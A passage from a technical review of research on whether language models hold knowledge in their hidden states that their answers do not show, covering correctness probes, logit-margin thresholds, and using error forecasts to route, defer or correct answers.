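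Each scoring method gives its own K. Gekhman and colleagues tested three scores based on output probabilities: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They compared these with a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score from its hidden states gives a higher average K than every score from output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

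They illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. These are Gemma 2 9B's scores for six candidate answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
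| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs, and K is the fraction in which the right answer scores higher. When the score is the model's probability of generating the answer, "Volvo" scores above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores above two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call full knowledge.

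Full knowledge in this sense doesn't require much confidence. The probe gave "Volvo" an 8% chance of being right, just above the 6.5% for "BMW Group". A rule that accepted only answers above 50% would have rejected all six answers.

### The experiment

Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unique. They tested the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, taking one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so they added it to the candidates. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers, and its weighted accuracy was above 99% in a human check of 1,080 of its decisions.

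The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. It led the best output score by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so if an output score ordered half of the pairs correctly, a 40% lead would mean the probe ordered 70% correctly. P(True) was always the best of the three output scores, so the models were better at judging a proposed answer than at generating one.

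The choice of training examples matters for this result. If the researchers had trained the probe on the model's own answers, most of the right answers would have come from questions the model could answer, and most of the wrong ones from questions it couldn't. The probe could then have done well by detecting whether the model could answer the question, and it would have given "Volvo" and "BMW" similar scores. Made-up wrong answers carry another risk, because the model would assign many of them a very low probability and the probe might learn to measure probability instead of correctness.

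Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They used the greedy answer as the right example, then sampled more answers at temperature 2 and picked a wrong one at random. If the model knows the answer, its hidden states should contain information that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. They didn't test whether the other training methods would have worked less well.

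With their method, the probe could still use probability as a cue, since the right answer in each pair is the model's greedy choice and the wrong one often appeared only at a high temperature. But the probe beat the probability scores on the test questions, which it would not have done if it had learned only to measure probability.

### Right answers that the model never generates

For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. Gekhman and colleagues looked for cases within this group where the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01 and the probe still ranked it above every wrong answer. These cases made up 7.2% of all questions. (The paper's introduction gives 9%, which leaves out the condition on probability.)

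Luck explains some of these cases when there are few candidates. With five wrong answers and one right one, a random ranking puts the right one first a sixth of the time. But the spouse questions average more than 200 different candidates each, based on the reported counts, so luck should rarely put the right answer first there.

A bigger concern is that the added answers took their wording from Wikidata, the database behind the questions, while the model wrote all the other candidates. The right answers in the training set also matched Wikidata's wording exactly, so the probe may have learned to favour answers that look like database entries. Adding wrong names from Wikidata to the candidates would show how much this matters.

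Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found a related effect without using a probe. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy. In tests on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered it.

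The first token also reveals part of the answer, because a few letters can rule out most names. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared right and wrong starts that had the same type of answer and the same prior probability. The models continued the right starts more confidently, even when those starts were not among their own top candidates. This suggests that models miss some answers because they choose the wrong first token, although they could complete those answers from the right one. But the right start is hard to find without the answer key. Trying different first characters helped little, because the models still preferred their own wrong start.

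In many of these errors, the model also came close to giving the right answer. The cue corrected about two-thirds of errors when the first token of the right answer had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand.

Larger models also fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model also answered four separate questions about it correctly most of the time. The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first.

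These definitions widen the gap, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but counts as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Still, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but didn't directly know. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems to be available only from hidden states. That could also apply to Gekhman and colleagues' results, since they worded each question only one way.

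### How much accuracy does the probe add?

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose one of the model's 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The oracle is a hypothetical perfect judge that chooses a right answer whenever the samples include one.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
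| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Oracle | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on the greedy answer by 2.5 points, a relative gain of 12%. When a right answer was among the candidates, the probe chose one only slightly more than half the time (23.7 out of 44.3). Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised accuracy by a further 8.3 points. This requires the answer key, so it can't be used in practice, but it shows that part of the problem was that sampling didn't always produce a right answer.

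Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, only 1 point over its greedy answer. A high K doesn't guarantee that the right answer ranks first. With one right answer and 200 wrong ones, a K of 0.95 still means that ten wrong answers rank above the right one.

The comparison doesn't include choosing the answer with the highest P(True), although P(True) was the best output score on K. Asking the model to judge its own samples might therefore recover some of the 2.5 points without a probe.

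### Is it a fair contest?

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible score based on output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with three such scores. They trained none of the three, but they trained the probe on 4,000 labelled answers to the same four kinds of question. The probe could have learned that a manufacturer is usually a company and not a group of engines. This would lower its score for "BMW engines" and raise K, even if the probe used no information about who makes the Volvo B58.

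Calibrating P(True) wouldn't make the comparison fairer, because K, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. A stronger baseline would be a classifier that combined several output scores and learned from the same labels as the probe, or a better prompt for P(True). In the Volvo example, counting ties as half would also raise P(True)'s count from 5 to 5.5 of the eight pairs.

The probe's lead depends heavily on which output score it is compared with. For Llama, the lead was 14% over P(True) but considerably larger over the two scores based on the probability of generating the answer. In a test of logical conclusions, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found most of the probe's signal in the model's untrained output scores.

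Another useful control would be to train the same probe on a different model's hidden states, as Ashuach and colleagues did for questions alone. If those states ranked the answers equally well, the probe's lead would be weaker evidence about what the tested model has learned. The experiment shows that a trained probe can rank a model's answers better than three common output scores, but not that the output probabilities lack the extra information the probe uses.

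### When the right answer is already in the prompt

A multiple-choice prompt lists the right answer, so it does not have to be generated. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A knowledge probe predicted the correct option, and a prediction probe predicted the option the model would choose. The table gives the models' accuracy and how many percentage points the knowledge probe added to it.

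| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 58.8% | +21.3 |
| Age stereotypes (BBQ) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 83.2% | +9.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 47.8% | +2.5 |
| Humanities (MMLU) | 58.6% | +3.4 | 59.9% | +2.6 |
| Science and technology (MMLU) | 54.7% | +0.2 | 65.2% | +0.2 |
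| Social sciences (MMLU) | 74.0% | −0.6 | 78.8% | +0.2 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 75.7% | 0.0 | 72.3% | −0.3 |

On most of the tests of ordinary knowledge, the probe did barely better than the model. If models often had the right answer in their hidden states but chose another option, the probe should have done clearly better. So for questions of this kind, much of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured may disappear once the model can see the candidate answers. But the two studies used different facts and models, and the knowledge probe could detect only linear signals.

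The large gains came from questions with a pattern that a probe can learn from labelled examples. In about half of the stereotype questions, the correct option is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose this option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias towards definite answers overrides what the model has encoded. But the probe may instead have learned how often "undetermined" is correct in this dataset. TruthfulQA could have a similar pattern, since its questions were written to make a popular wrong answer tempting. Comparing the probe with the same model given a few solved examples would help separate these explanations.

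Qwen got 91.6% of the GSM8K math problems right when it could write out a solution, but 47.8% when it had to choose an option immediately. The probe raised the lower figure by only 2.5 points, possibly because the model hasn't yet done the calculation when the probe reads its hidden state.

Park and colleagues also changed the hidden states so that the prediction probe would give the same scores as the knowledge probe. Leaving out constants, the new state is

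h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(Kᵀh − Pᵀh)

Here P and K are the weights of the prediction and knowledge probes, and K no longer means the share of ordered pairs. The term in the last brackets is the difference between the two probes' scores, and the rest of the formula gives the smallest change to h that removes it. Applying this change at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%.

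This shows that the prediction probe's directions affect which answer the model gives. It is weaker evidence that the model's hidden states already contained the right answers, because the method feeds the knowledge probe's answer back into the model. If the knowledge probe had relied on patterns in the dataset, the intervention would have raised accuracy in the same way. When Qwen answered the TruthfulQA questions in its own words, a one-layer version of the method raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

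Rare facts are a more likely place to find knowledge that a model can't use. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on multiple-choice questions about entities that appear exactly once in its public training data. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 54% correctly, while a linear probe for correctness scored 84%. These figures measure different things, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't directly comparable, although the abstract presents the difference as a gap between what the model encodes and what it expresses. A probe can also detect that an answer is wrong without being able to identify the right option. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose to 68% while the probe's score stayed at 84%.

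### From an option to its letter

A model can also lose the right answer when it converts its choice into a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied this step in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 easy four-option science questions. They trained probes to predict which option the model would choose, then reassigned the letters A to D without reordering the options.

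Just after the last option, the probes in the middle layers still identified the position of the chosen option, but not its new letter. Close to the answer, they identified the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to select an option first and attach the letter later.

Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the hidden state that the probes used with the same part from another version of the prompt. Making the change just after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, but making it at the final token before the answer letter had a strong effect. Information that a probe can decode early may therefore influence the answer only after the model has moved it to a later token.

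This suggests one way a probe could beat the model's own answer, if the model picked the right option but gave the wrong letter. However, these probes predicted the model's choice, which was probably right most of the time on such easy questions, so they don't reveal a separate signal for which answer is correct. Wong and colleagues also didn't measure how often models give the wrong letter for the right option.

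## Is that knowledge really absent from the model's output probabilities?

A model's answer contains much less information than the scores behind it. If a model always scores YES above NO, it gives the same answer to every question, but the size of the gap may still indicate which questions have YES as the correct answer. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may therefore have found only information that the output scores also contain. Villuri and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on a model whose answers contained no information.

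### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues used 30 logical arguments with 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas. The model read the premises and a proposed conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether it followed from them. It did in 600 of the 1,200 cases. The other 600 conclusions each had one change of meaning, usually a switch between a statement and its negation.

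Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers always tested the probe on an argument structure left out of its training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising structures.

Some of this signal reflects plausibility rather than logic. A probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, because many of the false conclusions look implausible on their own. The premises mattered most when a false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped their roles. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

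### A good ranking with a bad threshold

The logit margin is the difference between the model's output scores for two possible answers:

m = score of YES − score of NO

If the model has to choose between these two tokens, it answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries in the last layer's hidden state (after a final normalisation), so their margin is also a weighted sum of those entries. It works like a linear probe whose weights come from the model's own output layer instead of from labelled answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, with no extra training.

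An invented example shows how such a good ranking can produce useless answers:

| | Margins | Answers with threshold 0 | Answers with threshold 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid conclusions | 3.9, 3.5, 3.0 | YES, YES, YES | YES, YES, YES |
| Invalid conclusions | 3.2, 2.6, 2.1 | YES, YES, YES | YES, NO, NO |
| Correct answers | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. But all six margins are positive, and the model answers YES every time. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2.9 leaves the ranking unchanged and corrects two of the three errors.

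Qwen3-0.6B's real margins followed this pattern. All 1,200 were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until each structure had been held out once. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

Using the median margin as the threshold also gave 81%, without any labelled answers. This works because exactly half of the conclusions were valid, and someone using the model would rarely know that proportion. A threshold fitted for one wording of the question worked less well for others. Where the offsets of two wordings differed by about two standard deviations, accuracy was only 63% to 75%.

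Putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting a threshold. The mean margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUROC barely changed (0.880 without examples, 0.893 with them), so the examples seem mainly to have shifted the margins rather than taught the model logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90%, which a better threshold alone could not have done.

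The offset also explained much of the effect of prompt wording in other models. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the mean margin moved further from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Chat training does not seem to be the original cause of the offset, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had one of 2.6 standard deviations.

### Wrong threshold, missed information or no information

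When a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can suggest why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish these cases:

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | One fitted number |
| Information missed by the output | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to hidden states |
| No information found | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

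The last diagnosis is limited to what a linear probe can find. A model can also have more than one problem. Qwen3-0.6B mostly had a wrong threshold, but the probe still beat the margin by 0.076, so the output also missed some information. This lead was much smaller in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
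| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers scored worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's because 113 of the larger model's replies contained neither YES nor NO, and these counted as errors. The margins for those replies were still mostly informative.

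Part of the drop in the probe's lead is a ceiling effect. When the margin's AUROC is 0.980, a probe can improve on it by at most 0.020. The lead fell from 0.076 to 0.008, but as a share of the possible improvement it fell only from about 67% to 40%. The practical gain in the larger models was still small. For Qwen3-4B, the probe gave the right verdict on about 52 of the model's 82 errors but a wrong one on about 30 cases the model had answered correctly.

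### The maze test

False conclusions that look implausible could raise the scores of both the margin and the probe. To rule this out, Villuri and colleagues built a second task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a statement about the ant's final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone did not indicate whether it was true. A probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500.

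Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little information to find. This shows that the method doesn't produce a large gap between the probe and the answers on every task.

The margin scored 0.587 on paths of two or three moves and the probe scored 0.704, so more than half of the probe's above-chance performance was missing from the margin. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their logic task supports this, but their cleanest task gives a different result for the smallest model. The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit the threshold account better. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

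### When the ranking is reversed

A wrong threshold can reduce a model's accuracy to chance, but it can't push the AUROC of the margin below 0.5, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Villuri and colleagues found an AUROC far below 0.5 when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. When Qwen3-4B had to answer B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round. The model had separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones but attached the wrong letters to them.

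*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found reversed rankings on a more natural task, judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Probes on six open base models and their chat-trained versions separated the two kinds of text well, as did simple classifiers based on word frequencies. The models' own output scores separated them poorly and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On average, chat training worsened this separation by the equivalent of an AUROC drop from 0.50 to about 0.40.

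Commercial models showed both problems in a pilot test with short chat messages. None of the four models labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, which suggests that its threshold for labelling a message as AI was wrong. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, so its ranking was reversed.

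Chat training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes decoded their truth almost perfectly in every model Laubrock tested, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until after chat training. The output can therefore lack information that is easy to find in the hidden states, and further training can correct this.

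### Answers the model writes itself

In most earlier experiments on hidden states, the model wrote an answer instead of judging one. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion of each argument. They then predicted whether each conclusion was correct from ten visible features, such as its length, format and completeness.

These features matched or outperformed the probes. With correctness labels based on keywords, they scored 0.870 on argument structures left out of training, compared with 0.856 for a probe. With labels from two stronger language models, they beat the probe on Qwen3-4B by 12 to 13 points (0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking). The probed models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the error was visible in the text.

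The keyword labels were also misleading. They marked 15.7% of answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under the stricter labels. An answer can contain the right words without stating the right conclusion, and a probe trained on keyword labels learns partly to detect those words. Testing on new structures doesn't expose this problem, because those tests use the same keyword labels.

Before the answer began, four features related to difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new structures. Seo and colleagues tried to measure this same problem of question-side information with a text encoder.

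These results don't apply directly to short factual answers. "Hartford" and "New Haven" are both complete, well-formed answers, so length and format can't show which one is the capital of Connecticut. But for long answers and written reasoning, a probe should have to outperform a classifier that uses the visible text.

### Could a wrong threshold explain hidden factual knowledge?

A wrong threshold can't by itself explain the average 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found between their probe and the best output score, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer to a question ranks higher.

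Giving a yes-or-no verdict also differs from recalling a name. In the logic task, the model is given the proposed conclusion and can only answer YES or NO. When it has to name someone's spouse, there are thousands of candidates, and the right name may not appear in 1,000 samples. Adjusting a threshold between two tokens would not make the model generate that name. Villuri and colleagues also used synthetic tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from their results how much factual knowledge is missing from the output scores.

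Their results still raise doubts about how Gekhman and colleagues measured the output. P(True), the strongest output score in that study, is a probability, so when it is close to 1, even large differences in the logits barely change it. In the Volvo example, a right and a wrong answer got the same score. The logit margin between "True" and "False" might separate answers whose P(True) scores are equal or nearly equal.

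The output also contains far more information than one margin. In *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether there was a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that could affect the answer, such as how blurred the image was. A linear probe given a larger set of top-scoring tokens could also recover the sphere's size and material, which the question didn't mention.

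A model whose last hidden state has 3,584 entries may compute scores for more than 100,000 tokens, each a weighted sum of those entries. Together, the scores therefore normally determine the last hidden state, so any linear probe on that state could be rewritten as a weighted sum of the scores. If any function of the output counts, knowledge can be absent from the output only when it exists in an earlier layer or at another token and doesn't reach the final state. The practical question is whether a simple measure computed from the output can recover the knowledge.

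A decisive test could reuse Gekhman and colleagues' questions and candidate answers, and add wrong names that follow the same database wording as the right ones. It would compare the probe with the logit margin between "True" and "False" under several wordings, and with a classifier trained on output scores from the same labelled answers. Leaving one kind of fact, such as authorship, out of training would stop the probe and the classifier from relying on what a typical answer looks like.

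If the output scores did as well as the probe, the model's output would reflect its knowledge when it judges an answer, and the failure would lie in generating one. If the probe still did clearly better, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger. Park and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that the probe's advantage may be small for ordinary knowledge, but their study tested different facts.

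### Errors on facts the model can state

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge without a correctness probe, by asking about the same fact in different ways. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three open models trivia questions and collected one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. Then they changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate or by imitating a real user's request for help.

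The models now got 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong, depending on the model, question set and type of prompt. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

Six right answers are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem, because Simhi and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5. With two possible one-token answers, this setting squares the ratio of their probabilities. A model that favours the right answer by 75% to 25% then gives it 90% of the time and gets all five samples right 59% of the time (0.9^5). Some of the "known" facts may therefore have been close calls, where a small change in wording could change the answer. Close calls don't easily explain all the errors, though, since the models made 9% to 43% of them with high certainty.

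On trivia questions, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly. Roy and colleagues' steering corrected no errors in their trivia tests. That may be partly because most of those errors came from facts the models didn't know, though their method was also different.

Newer commercial models also make errors of this kind. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues asked models to choose between two similar scientists, as in Tong and colleagues' main test. Each description fitted both scientists except for one decisive detail. One question described a theoretical physicist who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics and offered Edward Witten and Albert Einstein as choices. The models also answered a separate yes-or-no question about that detail for each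 scientist, in this case whether he had won the prize. The paper calls these yes-or-no questions "probes", but they are ordinary test questions and don't use hidden states.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a low thinking setting chose the wrong scientist in 699 of 2,925 cases. It answered both separate questions correctly in 424 of those 699 cases (60.66%). Across eight combinations of model and thinking setting, this share ranged from 36% to 80%. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, Claude's errors fell from 699 to 5, so it could nearly always make the comparison when given the facts.

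Lucky guesses could inflate the 60.66%. In another 266 errors, Claude answered exactly one of the two separate questions correctly. If it knew one fact and guessed the other each time, about as many guesses would have been right by chance. Subtracting 266 from the 424 errors where it answered both correctly leaves 158, or 23% of all errors, where it knew both facts. This correction is probably too large, because it assumes that every wrong answer was a 50/50 guess. The two questions have opposite answers, so a model that always answered "no" when unsure would never get both right by luck.

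Even when the model knows both facts separately, the error can also be hard for a hidden-state probe to detect. Existing probes scored low in Tong and colleagues' tests. The model may never retrieve the decisive fact while reading the description.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising and producing an answer. GPT-5 could recall 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, but only 74% when the question reversed it. For example, a model may name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Listing the options helps with both kinds of question, so it doesn't explain why the gap disappeared. On those reverse questions,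 the model's output showed the knowledge only when the prompt listed the right name.

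## What can be done with a forecast of error?

A system that expects an answer to be wrong can act before the user sees it. Its main options are to:

- show the answer anyway, perhaps with a warning;
- decline to answer, or hand the question to a person;
- look the matter up and answer with the documents in the prompt;
- pass the question to a stronger model, or let the same model reason for longer;
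- stop early, which saves the cost of a reply that would probably be useless.

### What a threshold does

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A probe flags every answer that scores below a threshold, including 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 160 of the right ones. If the system withholds the flagged answers, it shows 700, of which 640 are right, so the accuracy of the answers users see rises from 80% to 91%. But 53% of the withheld answers are also right.

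When errors are rarer, the probe flags more right answers for each error it catches. The table shows the same probe, which flags 70% of errors and 20% of right answers, used on a model that makes only 50 errors.

| | 200 errors in 1,000 | 50 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 140 | 35 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 | 190 |
| Share of flagged answers that were right | 53% | 84% |
| Accuracy of all answers | 80% | 95% |
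| Accuracy of the answers shown | 91% | 98% |

The probe could have the same AUROC in both columns, so AUROC alone can't show whether declining is worthwhile. That also depends on what a mistake costs. Alkiek and colleagues judge their system by

cost = wrong answers shown + λ × seconds of delay + μ × questions deferred to a person

Here λ is the penalty for a second's delay and μ the penalty for a deferral, both measured in wrong answers. Suppose μ is 0.3 and λ is 0. In the left column, deferring 300 questions incurs a penalty of 90 and avoids 140 errors. In the right column, deferring 225 questions incurs a penalty of 67.5 and avoids only 35 errors, so the system would do better to show every answer. If the probabilities are calibrated, the system should defer when the chance of an error is above μ.

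False alarms do less harm if the system passes flagged questions to a stronger model, because that model will often answer them correctly too. If it gets 225 of the 300 flagged questions right, overall accuracy is 86.5% and every question gets an answer. This takes 300 calls to the more expensive model, of which 160 are unnecessary because the first model had already answered correctly.

A system can also use a forecast of error to decide when to look up information or get help. In *What Am I Missing?*, a probe's score decides when a model gets help from a teacher model. A forecast might also show whether the help was useful, since Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK), a model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, rose when relevant articles were in the prompt.

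### Thinking longer or asking a person

Alkiek and colleagues built their system, HARISSA, for models that run on local hardware, where there may be no stronger model to ask. On a single device, Qwen3.5 4B first answers directly. If a probe on the finished answer gives it too low a score, the model discards the answer and reasons at length. These are the results on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions:

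| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 |

HARISSA reasoned on only 29% of the questions. Deferring 8.7% of questions to a person then removed 32% of the remaining wrong answers. By these figures, a little under half of the deferred answers were right, a similar share to that in the invented example.

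The system can also use a question-only probe to skip an attempt that will probably fail. On the single device, this forecast was too weak to be useful, and the threshold that worked best on the development data never skipped a direct answer. The forecast helped on a server with four sizes of the model, where the system skipped the smallest size on most questions. Without this step, accuracy on MedQA was 6.3 points lower at a similar speed.

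### Passing questions to a stronger model

DRIFT, first posted in January 2026 as HALT, forecasts errors from the question and uses the forecast to route questions between models. The main model answers immediately if it is likely to be right, and uncertain questions go to a stronger model. The probe is a small transformer that combines the hidden states of the question's tokens from an intermediate layer. The probe adds less than 0.1% to the computation and can run while the main model is already writing, so it doesn't delay the answer.

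DRIFT's developers tested it with three models on four question sets, and it had the best AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations, by up to 13 points on a 100-point scale. On TriviaQA, it scored only 0.8 points higher than a simpler network on the last token's state, so the elaborate design contributed little there. The developers expect DRIFT to detect errors caused by missing knowledge, but not those caused by falsehoods learned from the training data or by faulty reasoning. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors based on real associations are hard to detect.

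One of DRIFT's results is hard to interpret. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, accuracy reportedly rises from 85.7% to 91.6% when the system rejects the least confident fifth of the questions. But the model's accuracy on TriviaQA is only 56.7% according to the paper's own label counts. Rejecting a fifth of the questions could raise that to at most 71% (56.7/80), even if every rejected answer were wrong. The higher figures must come from a different sample or measure something else, perhaps how often the probe's forecasts were right.

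Lugoloobi and colleagues give a detailed account of what routing saves. They trained a separate probe for each of five options: two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For each question, the router picks the option with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − λ × cost

where the cost is on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much it matters. Suppose a cheap model has an 80% chance of success at a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has a 90% chance at a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.79 and 0.80, so the router picks the expensive model. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.70, and it picks the cheap one.

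The table shows results on the MATH competition problems, where each option answers five times and the most common answer counts.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router with perfect forecasts | 95.7% | $6.37 |

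(The $12.56 includes the cost of reading each question with every candidate model, which the other figures leave out.)

The paper's main result is that the router costs about 70% less than high effort. But high effort cost more than three times as much as medium effort and was only 0.6 points more accurate, so always using medium effort would achieve most of that saving. Compared with medium effort, the router at λ = 0.2 was 0.3 points more accurate and cost 12% less. Routing with perfect forecasts would do far better, so the weakness is in the probes rather than the idea of routing.

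Results on two other test sets also depend on what the router is compared with. On GSM8K, one of the small models answered 94.5% of the questions correctly for $0.43 when used alone, and the router needed $0.47 to match it. On the AIME 2025 competition, the router matched the best option's 93.3% at 37% lower cost, but the test has only 30 problems, and the router got two more of them wrong with a slightly higher λ. The researchers tried many values of λ, whereas someone using the router would have to pick one in advance.

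### Changing the hidden state before the model answers

A system can also try to prevent the error. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FactCheckmate*, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025, trained a small neural network to predict errors from the average hidden state over the question. It was right more than 70% of the time on balanced data. When it predicts an error with enough confidence, a second network, g, adjusts the hidden state h at the question's last token:

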